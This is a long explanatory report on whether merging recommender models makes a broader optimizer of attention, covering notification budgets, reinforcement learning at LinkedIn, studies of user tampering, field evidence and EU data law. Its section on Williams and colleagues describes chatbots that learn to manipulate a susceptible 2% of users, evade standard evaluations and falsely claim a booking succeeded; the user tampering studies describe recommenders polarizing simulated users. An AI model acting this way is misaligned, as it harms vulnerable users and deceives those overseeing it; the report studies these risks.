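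A single planner who counts all the opens sends six notifications and gets 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 opens. The teams send too many because each extra notification also makes the other team's notifications less likely to be opened, and the sender ignores that loss. With three teams, the total would rise to nine notifications and opens would fall to 1.35. The teams and the planner can all use the same model of how the person responds and differ only in which opens they count.

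Now suppose each notification carries a penalty of 0.3, in the same units as an open, because it may lead the person to turn notifications off. Suppose also that each open leads to one extra visit elsewhere in the app, which the planner counts but the teams don't.

| What matters | Two teams send | One planner sends |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only | 8 | 6 |
| Opens, with a cost of 0.3 per notification | 4 | 3 |
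| The same, with one extra visit elsewhere per open | 4 | 4.5 |

In the last row, each team values its own notifications at:

own notifications × (0.6 − 0.05 × total sent − 0.3)

This leads each to send two. The planner values every open twice, once for itself and once for the extra visit, and maximizes:

total sent × (2 × (0.6 − 0.05 × total sent) − 0.3)

The best total is 4.5 per week. The planner sends more than the teams do when each open leads, on average, to more than half an extra visit elsewhere.

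Merging control can therefore reduce the pressure on users, because it stops teams from ignoring the damage they do to one another. It can also increase that pressure, because it counts benefits elsewhere in the app that no single team had a reason to pursue. The 0.3 is the company's own expected loss, so a person who is annoyed but leaves notifications on and keeps visiting as before adds nothing to it.

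### Pinterest's weekly budget

Pinterest's older system, launched in early 2016, had much the same problem as the two teams. For each type of email, it predicted how likely a person was to click and set a waiting period before it could send that type again. The wait was shorter for people who clicked often. But nothing limited the total across types, so adding a new type increased the number of emails people received. A test of the new type would show more visits, and engineers couldn't tell whether that was because the emails were good or because there were more of them.

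The replacement gives each person a weekly budget of notifications and spreads it over the week. On a day with budget left, a ranker picks the best available notification. The budget covers only recommendations, not legal notices or messages from friends.

To set the budgets, Pinterest needed a measure of what a notification adds. Click probability is a poor guide because the people most likely to click are often those who would have visited anyway. Zhao's first formula corrects for this:

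value = (1 − P(visit without a notification)) × P(click)

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Person | P(visit anyway) | P(click) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits almost daily | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Visits now and then | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Has nearly stopped visiting | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In Pinterest's data, the value of a notification was highest for people active on roughly 4 to 15 of the past 28 days. But the formula treats a person's unprompted visits and notification clicks as independent, which made it undervalue notifications to very active people. It also gives a second notification in a week the same value as the first.

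Pinterest therefore trained a model to predict the outcome it cared about, such as daily use, for each possible number of notifications. If a person would be active on 2.0 days with no notifications, 2.4 with one and 2.5 with two, the first notification adds 0.4 days and the second adds 0.1. The system can then choose the most valuable notifications across all users.

Zhao reported that total notification volume fell considerably. Click rates rose by 20% for email and 17% for push notifications, while the number of push notifications fell by 5%. With average email volume held equal, the new centrally planned system sent more emails to casual users, whose habits notifications were most likely to change, and fewer to people who had almost stopped visiting.

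Instagram sent a daily digest of stories mainly to people with a high predicted click rate (Meta, 2022). Many of them were active users who would have seen the stories without it. When Instagram instead chose recipients by how much difference the digest was likely to make, it sent substantially fewer digests without reducing engagement.

Other companies have made the limits more personalized but kept central control of them. Twitter used to cap daily push notifications at the same number for everyone, balancing daily users against how many people it could still reach. It later gave different groups of users different limits, according to X's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume*. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has planned each person's notifications before the day begins, under one budget for the whole service. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*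 (2026) compares that method with a newer one in terms of active days, computing resources and how many people turn off notifications.

### Reinforcement learning at LinkedIn

A single LinkedIn service, Air Traffic Controller, makes delivery decisions for the whole site. In its 2025 version, a ranking model scores all notifications waiting for a member and picks the best. A second model then decides whether to send it as a push notification, show it as a badge on the app icon, or hold it back. LinkedIn can therefore control interruptions centrally even though the feed, job search and ads have separate rankers.

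The second model is the result of several years' work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. The quantity it tries to maximize is:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. Suppose a notification brings 0.10 extra visits today but annoys the member enough to lose 0.02 visits on each of the next ten days. With γ at 0.5 per day, the discounted losses add up to 0.02 visits, so sending looks worthwhile. With γ at 0.9, they add up to 0.117, so it is better to wait.

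*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) applied this to messages that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. The old system estimated how much a notification would raise a member's chance of visiting, relative to the chance without it. An increase from 20% to 25% is a relative gain of 25%, while an increase from 80% to 85% is a relative gain of only about 6%. The system sent the notification if the gain was above a threshold, which took engineers one to three weeks to tune by hand in live tests.

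The new system received a reward whenever a member visited. In a week-long A/B test, it increased visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. The reward included no penalty for sending, so better timing alone was enough to make sending fewer notifications the better policy. Members also unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often, mostly because fewer were sent, and unfollows per notification fell by about 0.9%.

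Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to urgent notifications and gave the reward three parts:

reward = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted clicks − w₃ × notifications sent

Here engineers explicitly choose the trade-off between visits and interruptions by setting weights. They based their first weights on past experiments and on analyses of how each metric related to the company's long-term goals. They then trained systems with different weights and compared them on recorded data. Systems that gave more weight to visits sent more notifications.

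LinkedIn trained the system on records of past decisions so that members would not be exposed to a half-trained version. Such training tends to overestimate the value of actions that appear rarely in the records. In an earlier simulation by Yuan and colleagues, only 38 of 128 trained systems did better than the one that had generated their data. To counter the overestimation, LinkedIn used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little evidence in the records.

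Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, replaced that method with a transformer. The model takes in a short history of situations, actions and results, and learns which action came before results of a given quality. In live use, engineers set a target, such as results better than 70% of those that usually follow in a similar situation. The model predicts what that target means for the member and chooses an action to match.

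This design keeps the rewards separate, so LinkedIn can set a higher target for clicks without retraining the model, and can set different targets for different groups of members. In a series of A/B tests, setting a higher click target raised the click rate.

| System | Compared with | Visits | Notifications sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for visits (Yuan and colleagues) | Hand-tuned threshold | +0.30% | −3.49% | +4.53% |
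| Three-part reward, conservative (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Best earlier prediction system | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.26% |
| Three-part reward, not conservative (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Best earlier prediction system | No significant change | +7.72% | −7.79% |
| Transformer (Ocejo and colleagues) | Conservative system | +0.72% | −1.68% | No significant change |

The third system sent nearly 8% more notifications without a significant gain in visits, and the number of weekly users fell by 0.69%. The conservative version raised weekly users by 0.18%. Even if the weights penalize interruptions, a system that misjudges the effect of sending a notification can still send too many.

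The transformer's results don't isolate the benefit of the new method, because the transformer also used more than ten times as many input features as the old system. LinkedIn couldn't train the old system reliably with that many. The successful systems all sent fewer notifications and got more visits, which is better for LinkedIn and probably for most members. But their baselines had been tuned for years, so the results mainly show that timing and selection could still be improved.

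### Instagram's penalties for repetition

On Instagram, surfaces compete for notifications more visibly. A notification may point to a story, a reel or a post in Feed, and a system that learns from clicks may keep promoting the surface a person used most recently. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a layer that counteracts this without retraining the models underneath. It multiplies each notification's predicted relevance R by a factor D:

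score = R × D

D = (1 − w₁ × p₁) × (1 − w₂ × p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification resembles a recent one in a particular respect, such as its author or product surface, and 0 otherwise. Each w is a penalty between 0 and 1 that engineers can adjust.

Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for a repeated author and 0.3 for a repeated surface. Another story from the same friend, with a relevance of 0.10, scores 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042 and ranks below a reel by somebody else with a relevance of 0.05 and no penalty. The top-ranked notification must still pass a minimum quality bar. If the bar is 0.06, the story would have passed without the penalties, but with them neither notification does. This is presumably how a rule for variety also reduces the number of notifications.

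Meta reported that the framework significantly reduced the number of notifications per day and raised the click rate, but it published no figures. Dropping the weakest notifications should raise the click rate anyway, so the increase does not show whether people visited more or less. Meta planned to strengthen the penalties as a person receives more notifications or gets them closer together, which would make the layer more like Pinterest's budget.

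### What a short test can miss

Most of these results come from tests that lasted a week or two, and Yuan and colleagues name the one-week period as a limitation of their work. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that filtered out irrelevant notifications for more than a year. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, so a company that decided after a week would have rejected the change, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

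This is probably because some visits stop as soon as the reminders do, while people only slowly become willing to look at notifications again. Sigerson and colleagues give no effect sizes, so the eventual gain may have been small. The workshop's participants also thought that such reversals were rare, and that they are overrepresented in published accounts because they make better stories. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

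More often, an effect changes in size. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. On social media, a ranking change may take about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily users. If the effect builds smoothly, a one-week test would show only about 15% of the long-term effect.

Short tests also leave out people who do not open the app during the test, which matters for notifications meant to bring people back. A short-term metric can also stop predicting long-term results once teams aim for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement after seven days and engagement after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise seven-day engagement without having the same effect on 60-day engagement.

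## Is a merged model a more general optimizer of attention?

Merging gives a recommender more information about each user. It does not by itself give the recommender more control, a broader goal or a reward that covers a longer period. Companies make those choices separately. Pinterest, for example, has given several separate rankers a common reward that covers multiple surfaces. It is unknown how much joint control would add to such a reward. In simulations, recommenders have learned to change users in ways that make them easier to engage, but real people may not respond as simulated users do.

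### Five properties to check

An optimizer of attention chooses its actions to increase some measure of engagement. It is more general if it can do so in more places, by more means or over longer periods. Five properties make the claim testable:

- What the system observes, which may be one surface's log or a person's behavior everywhere.
- Which actions it controls, from the order of one list to when to interrupt someone and how many ads to show.
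- How broad its objective is, from clicks in one slot to total use of the app.
- How far ahead training rewards it, whether for the next action, the rest of the session or the following months.
- Whether training credits it for changing users, so that a recommendation scores better because it made the person easier to engage later.

The last two are easy to confuse, but a company could reward a recommender for next month's visits without rewarding it for changing the person's tastes. It would do this by judging next month's items against the tastes the person has today.

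| | Separate rankers | Central teacher with serving models | One model acting on every surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Mostly its own surface, unless engineers add data from others | Every surface in training, though serving models may receive less | Every surface |
| Controls | One list each | Nothing directly, since the serving models order the lists | Every list, and possibly timing and ad load |
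| Objective | Set by each team or by the company | Set by each team or by the company | Could be one total, or a different one for each surface |

The training target determines how far into the future outcomes count and whether the model gets credit for changes in users. Engineers can set this target in any of the three designs.

GEM, as Li and colleagues at Meta describe it, is the clearest example of a central teacher. The design in the last column is still mostly a plan. Meta quotes Zuckerberg as saying that its combined system for Facebook, Instagram and ads would "effectively run our family of apps and business". Running the apps would give the system much more control than predicting clicks does, but Zuckerberg did not say which decisions it would make.

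### What merging could add

A shared model can combine evidence from different surfaces. If someone searches for help with insomnia, ignores notifications in the morning and watches videos at 2 a.m., each surface's log contains only part of the pattern. Together, the logs might predict when this person finds it hard to stop watching. A recommender could use that prediction to suggest something calming or to keep the person awake, and a target based on viewing time favors whichever produces more viewing.

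A general model's skills may also carry over to new surfaces, as 360Brew's offline tests suggested. If so, the model could hold attention on a new surface before any data has been collected there.

Merging also changes how failures spread. Suppose an app has ten surfaces, and any ranker has a 5% chance each year of learning a harmful shortcut, such as favoring misleading headlines because they attract clicks. If the ten rankers fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is:

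1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The chance that all ten separate models fail in the same year is practically zero. With one model for all ten surfaces, the chance of any failure is 5%, but a failure affects every surface. The expected number of affected surfaces is 0.5 a year in both cases, so merging makes failures rarer but larger. A large failure may be harder to notice because there is no unaffected surface for comparison, though engineers can fix it in one place.

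Actual systems fall between these extremes. Separate rankers often learn from similar clicks and are judged by similar metrics, so their failures are not independent. Surfaces that share a model can also behave differently after fine-tuning. For example, Pinterest's home feed and related pins handle new pins differently.

### Why merging may matter less than the objective

Most of the shared models now in use predict what a person will do next. Training does not reward such a model for making the person more likely to click tomorrow. Adding data from more surfaces improves its estimate of what the person already wants, but still does not reward it for changing those wants. The model can still change people's tastes as a side effect, since what they see affects what they come to like.

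Separate rankers can share a broad goal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest added one kind of reward to its rankers for the home feed, search, related pins and notifications. When a person sees a pin, Pinterest pairs that event with everything the person does later that day on any surface. The pin's reward adds up the values of later actions such as saves and downloads, with a discount like the one in LinkedIn's notification system that gives more credit to actions that happen sooner.

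If a save is worth 1 at the first step, and each further step multiplies that value by 0.9, a save at the third step is worth 0.81. A person who saves pins at both steps produces a reward of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Each ranker learns to predict these rewards alongside immediate actions, and its value formula combines the predictions. A pin in the home feed can therefore rank higher because it tends to lead to saves among related pins, even though a different model ranks those.

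The A/B tests compared each ranker with a version that predicted only immediate engagement. A successful session is a visit that includes at least one action such as a save or a search.

| Ranker with the added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Home feed | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Search | Searches that led to a meaningful action +0.25% |
| Related pins | Successful sessions +0.15% |
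| Notifications | Successful sessions +0.14%, weekly users about +0.11% |

Wang and colleagues write that the rankers become "jointly optimized" for a person's whole path through the app. In terms of the five properties, these separate models have a broad objective and a time horizon that extends to the end of the day, but each still controls only its own list.

Pinterest's choice of reward rests on correlations. Its engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saves and long exploration of related pins were among the best predictors of that change. Several measures of light browsing also seemed to predict it, but the relationship reversed once the engineers adjusted for how much people had seen. However, someone planning a new kitchen will save many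 pins and return often whatever Pinterest recommends, so the reward partly reflects people's existing motivation rather than the effect of the pins.

Another part of the project shows why a company would want surfaces to share a goal. Pinterest added a penalty to the home feed for pins that people opened and left within one second. Results improved on the home feed, but engagement fell elsewhere in the app, and less frequent users became less active over time. Engineers cut the limit to half a second for those users. In a month-long test of this version, time spent in the whole app rose by 0.35%, and the trend in active users was positive for both frequent and less frequent users.

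Companies can also optimize for much longer-term outcomes without merging surfaces. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify credits a recommendation for the listening habit it helps to form over months. In repeated A/B tests, this increased engagement with the app. Forming a habit changes the user, so this training target has the last of the five properties whether or not Spotify merges its rankers.

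### What joint control could add to a common goal

Rankers that share a goal may still fail to find the best combination of actions. Suppose Pinterest's home feed and notifications can each promote either recipes or travel to a certain person, and the combinations lead to these numbers of visits a month:

| | Notifications promote recipes | Notifications promote travel |
|---|---|---|
| Home feed promotes recipes | 10 | 8 |
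| Home feed promotes travel | 8 | 12 |

If both start with recipes, changing either one alone lowers visits from 10 to 8. Two rankers that both optimize for total visits will therefore keep recipes, and each change will fail an A/B test that changes one surface at a time. A single controller can change both and reach 12 visits. Engineers could also find that combination by testing the two changes together, but with dozens of surfaces there are too many combinations to try.

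Joint control could also make it easier to change a person's tastes. A system optimized to increase viewing of travel videos next month might need to show some unpopular ones now. A feed ranker judged on its own clicks would score worse if it did this. A system that controls every surface could show those videos where a failed recommendation loses little engagement and benefit later on other surfaces. The gain from coordination could be large or negligible, and the results from Pinterest do not show which, because all of its rankers acted separately.

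### How a recommender could learn to change users

A recommender can raise its click rate by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. Three studies, all using simulated users, examine when software learns to make people more predictable.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the idea precisely. It compares a recommender with the same one trained in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people later like. If the two would choose differently in at least one situation, the real recommender exploits "user tampering". This definition separates a system that happens to influence people from one whose choices depend on that influence.

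The simulation shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each choice.

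With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on, and in the second half showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it simply recommended what they liked.

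A short calculation shows why the length of the session matters. Showing the strongly left-wing user seven right-wing posts costs:

7 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.1 clicks

If 23 posts remain, the tactic increases the expected total number of clicks when it raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post by more than 2.1 / 23, or about 9 percentage points. If only three remain, the rise would have to exceed 70 percentage points, which the 75% limit makes impossible. A recommender rewarded only for the next click would never use the tactic for its effect on later clicks.

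The polarizing tactic also worked on types of user that were absent from training, so the recommender had learned something more general than five fixed routines. But its advantage was small, because a simple alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the most successful source. The simulated users also stay for all 30 posts, however little they like them. Real people can close the app, so a run of unwelcome posts would reduce the recommender's reward far more.

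Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure the harm by asking whose tastes the recommendations suit. They represent a user's preferences u and an item x as lists of numbers, and calculate engagement as:

engagement = u₁ × x₁ + u₂ × x₂ + …

If a recommender changes a person's preferences, u, engagement can rise even though the items would have appealed less to the person at the start. The researchers therefore also score the same items against the person's initial preferences and against "natural" preferences, those the person would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

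| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over the long run, with penalties for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the long-run reward got the most engagement by moving people toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by people's original preferences, its recommendations were worth nothing. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, but less. Penalties solved most of the problem but reduced engagement by 30%, to about 8% below that of the short-sighted recommender.

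Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results show that this incentive can lead to manipulation, but not how often it does. Initial preferences are also an imperfect standard, because people often welcome a new interest. Pinterest now deliberately encourages new interests. When someone engages with a pin outside their established interests, Pinterest counts that example twice when training its home feed ranker. In a test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Whether a system is credited for changing users is therefore separate from whether the change is bad for them.

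The method could in principle work with real data. Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer preferences from past choices and predict how a new recommender would shift them. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too favorable. Judged by initial preferences, the long-run recommender had an estimated score of 1.28, while its true score was −0.08. A company that relied on such estimates might approve a system it should have rejected.

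### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

Training a model to predict only the next action may not remove the incentive that long horizons can create. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the process of selecting among models can bring it back. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. In a recommender, it can mean that people's interests change or that some kinds of people leave.

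One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

reward = (1 if it cooperated last round) − 0.5 × (1 if it cooperates now) − 0.5

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for one that never does. But a learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, because the benefit comes later. Learners given ordinary training almost never cooperated.

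The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because they had benefited from their earlier moves, so they were copied. In large populations, cooperation became common even though each learner still trained only on the current round.

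In a toy news recommender with 20 learners, the same selection process improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests faster and further. At a given level of accuracy, the change in interests was larger only when accuracy was above 60%. Weaker learners apparently could not exploit the opportunity to change users' interests, which suggests better prediction might make the problem worse.

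A/B testing resembles the simulation in a worrying way. A company that keeps whichever version of a ranker produces the most visits over a month is also selecting on long-run results, so a version that makes people more habitual users will tend to win, even if it was trained only on the next click. This is equally true of separate and merged rankers. However, selection by A/B test is much weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares a few versions designed by engineers instead of repeatedly copying the best of a large population.

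Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, another would benefit. An app could do something similar by frequently reassigning people to different versions of a ranker. The method worked well in the simple game but failed in the news recommender, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

### Evidence from real feeds

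Field studies show that a ranker can increase engagement without giving people what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the person, and the other the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the posts in random order without knowing in advance which feed each came from.

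The table gives differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings usually vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with latest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
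| Whether the reader wanted such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. People's ratings also slightly favored that ranking for posts overall, but not for political posts. The ranking covered one surface and used an ordinary value formula, so engagement can diverge from what people say they want even without a merged model.

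The comparison takes into account who people had chosen to follow, which matters because a feed partly reflects its user. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the data to study which accounts gain visibility, describes this as a common objection to audits that ignore users' behavior. But the study is a snapshot that did not change anyone's feed, so it cannot show whether months of engagement ranking would change what people like. Milli and colleagues point out that experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

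A randomized experiment in China shows a recommender changing its behavior after a brief disturbance. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long campaign on a short-video app in 2022, for which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each of those users had received one.

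The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to learning by the recommender, which had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. Their response to the sleep clips revealed that interest, and the app kept recommending related videos.

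The size of the effect calls for some caution. About 18.5% of the treated group received a sleep clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign worked only through that difference, then the average effect on a person who received a clip because of the campaign was:

2.18% / 0.162 ≈ 13% of an average user's total time

People on the app receive about 400 videos a day, so one clip of less than 30 seconds would have had a remarkable influence. Late-night users probably already spend more time on the app, so the rise would be smaller as a share of their own use.

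The explanation also differs from user tampering. On this account, the recommender discovered a taste that people already had, and its training need not have rewarded it for creating one. The difference may not matter much to the people kept awake. In the experiment, the recommender learned about this taste from one feed, but a merged model that shared its learning across surfaces could also use the discovery in notifications and ads.

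### How averages can hide harm to a few people

A system with detailed information about each person can treat people differently, so its average results may look good while it harms a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with chatbots rather than recommenders in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings.

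In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit, and their descriptions hinted that they were easily led. The others approved of sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their habits while still advising everyone else properly.

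Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, because the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a faulty tool, filtering led it to learn to talk people out of booking, instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded as it did without the filter.

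An A/B test of a recommender could miss such a pattern for the same reason. Suppose a new version lowers satisfaction by 10 points among 2% of users and raises it by 0.3 points among the rest. The average change is:

0.02 × (−10) + 0.98 × 0.3 = +0.09 points

The company would record an improvement. A merged model might be better at finding the 2%, because evidence that someone is susceptible could come from any surface.

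Applying these results to feeds is a large step, because a chatbot can write whatever would persuade a particular person, while a recommender has to choose from existing items. Williams and colleagues also simulated user approval with other language models instead of using real users. In exploratory tests, rewarding the chatbots over as many as ten steps did not make them clearly more harmful than rewarding them over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe. The tests do show that serious targeting can arise without long horizons.

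### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful test would hold prediction quality constant and vary only the objective and the control. A large app could randomly assign people to three versions for several months, with each person's version covering every surface:

| Version | Predictions | Goal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local goals | One shared model | Each surface's own engagement | Separate for each surface |
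| Common goal | The same shared model | Total engagement in the app | Separate for each surface |
| Joint control | The same shared model | Total engagement in the app | One system for all surfaces |

Comparing local goals with a common goal would measure what a broader objective adds, and comparing a common goal with joint control would measure what coordination adds. If joint control produced clearly more engagement than the common goal alone, a merged system would be a more general optimizer in a way that better prediction cannot explain. If the two performed about the same, the number of models would matter much less than the metric they optimize.

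The answer could be trusted only if all versions had the same reward period and the same limits on ads and notifications. Otherwise, joint control might win simply by interrupting people more. The versions would also have to remain equally good at prediction as they collected different data. Engineers could check this by showing everyone a few randomly chosen items and comparing how well each version predicted the responses.

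To find out whether people's tastes had changed, the company could then give everyone the same kind of feed for a month, using only data from before the experiment. If the feed used later data, a lasting difference could instead come from what the recommender had learned about people, as in the sleep campaign.

The test should measure other outcomes besides engagement, because the version with local goals would be maximizing parts of engagement and every other version would be maximizing it directly. Researchers should ask people at the start what they want from the app, and ask them some weeks after the test whether their time was well spent and which version they would keep. Both answers are necessary because someone whose tastes have changed may sincerely approve of the change, and someone who kept to an earlier plan may have missed something worth discovering. The survey should also include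 people who stopped using the app, since they may be the least satisfied.

Such a test is feasible for a large platform. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in a yes-or-no answer, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 40,000 answers per version

If 5% of people respond, that means inviting 800,000 people per version. The sample needed to detect harm to a susceptible 2% depends on how severe the harm is. Detecting a ten-point difference within that group would require about 400 answers from its members, or 400,000 invitations per version at the same response rate. The researchers would also have to identify the group from data collected before the experiment, because the treatment might affect who appears susceptible.

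## What do law and user controls limit?

European Union law limits shared models mainly by restricting which personal data a company may combine. It puts far fewer limits on what a model is optimized for. The two most important laws are the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is meant to curb the market power of the largest technology companies, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle content and risk. Neither has specific rules for a model that learns across product surfaces, so several basic questions remain open.

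### Consent to combine data

Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the European Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach users. A gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from any of its other services, or to use data from one service in another that it provides separately. If the person refuses, the company may ask again at most once a year.

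Six companies had to comply from March 2024, according to vzbv (2024), the federation of German consumer organizations. They included Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, but not Netflix or Pinterest.

The rule applies to services, which are often much larger than surfaces. Meta argued that Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Marketplace and its ads system formed a single service. The European Commission treated them as separate in its *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2023). Under its test, services in different legal categories are separate even if a company offers them as one product. Services in the same category are also separate if people or businesses use them for different purposes.

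| Data that Meta might pool | Does Article 5(2) require consent? |
|---|---|
| Instagram Feed, Stories and Reels | Probably not, since they appear to belong to one service |
| Instagram and Facebook | Yes |
| Instagram activity and the ads system | Yes |
| Facebook and Marketplace | Only if Marketplace is a separate service |

The last row became less certain in June 2026, when the EU's General Court annulled Marketplace's designation but upheld Messenger's (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, press release, 2026). Article 5(2) also covers combining data with data from services that are not themselves designated, so the annulment alone does not let Meta pool Marketplace data freely.

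Meta could therefore probably merge most of Instagram's organic rankers without asking for consent, but it would need consent for its planned joint system for Facebook, Instagram and ads. This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect competition than as a way to protect users' attention. *The Law and Economics of Art. 5(2) DMA* (Zolna, 2025) explains that combining data can entrench Meta's main services and strengthen its other products.

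In its first compliance report, Meta (2024) described how it offers these choices in the EU and some neighboring countries. People can keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate, but they then lose features such as posting to both at once. They get separate choices for ads, Messenger, Marketplace, games and dating. Meta says it does not combine WhatsApp data with data from these services.

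### The cases against Meta

The DMA rule grew out of a German case. In 2019, Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining personal data from different sources without consent, according to *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) by the European consumer organization BEUC. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on July 4, 2023 that a competition authority may consider breaches of privacy law when it decides whether a company has abused its dominance. Meta had argued that it needed the data to provide personalized content and smooth use of its products. The Court doubted this, partly because people can use Facebook without using Meta's other services, but left the final assessment to the German court.

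The judges also held that users of a dominant company can give valid consent, provided they can refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service. If users refuse, the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

Meta relied on that phrase in November 2023, when it began asking people in the EU to accept personalized ads or pay a monthly fee for no ads. On April 23, 2025, the Commission found that this choice breached Article 5(2) and fined Meta €200 million. The decision covers March to November 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, the main objection was that Meta had not offered a version that used less personal data but was otherwise equivalent to the personalized one.

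In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025) replies for Meta that the Commission ignored the 2023 ruling. That ruling supports charging a fee in some cases, but the judges were interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They did not decide whether a paid alternative alone would satisfy the DMA. Meta appealed the Commission's decision in July 2025.

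Meta introduced a free option with less personalized ads in November 2024 and later revised it. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the European Commission announced another version for January 2026 and promised to gather evidence on its effects. BEUC found that people still have to choose between ads and no ads before the new screens show the less personalized option. People who choose that option also get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC is not neutral, since it has filed complaints against Meta, but it documented the design with screenshots.

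Meta warned in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its first-quarter filing, that regulators might impose more changes during the appeal. Ireland's privacy regulator was also still reviewing the subscription model. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on the January version since then.

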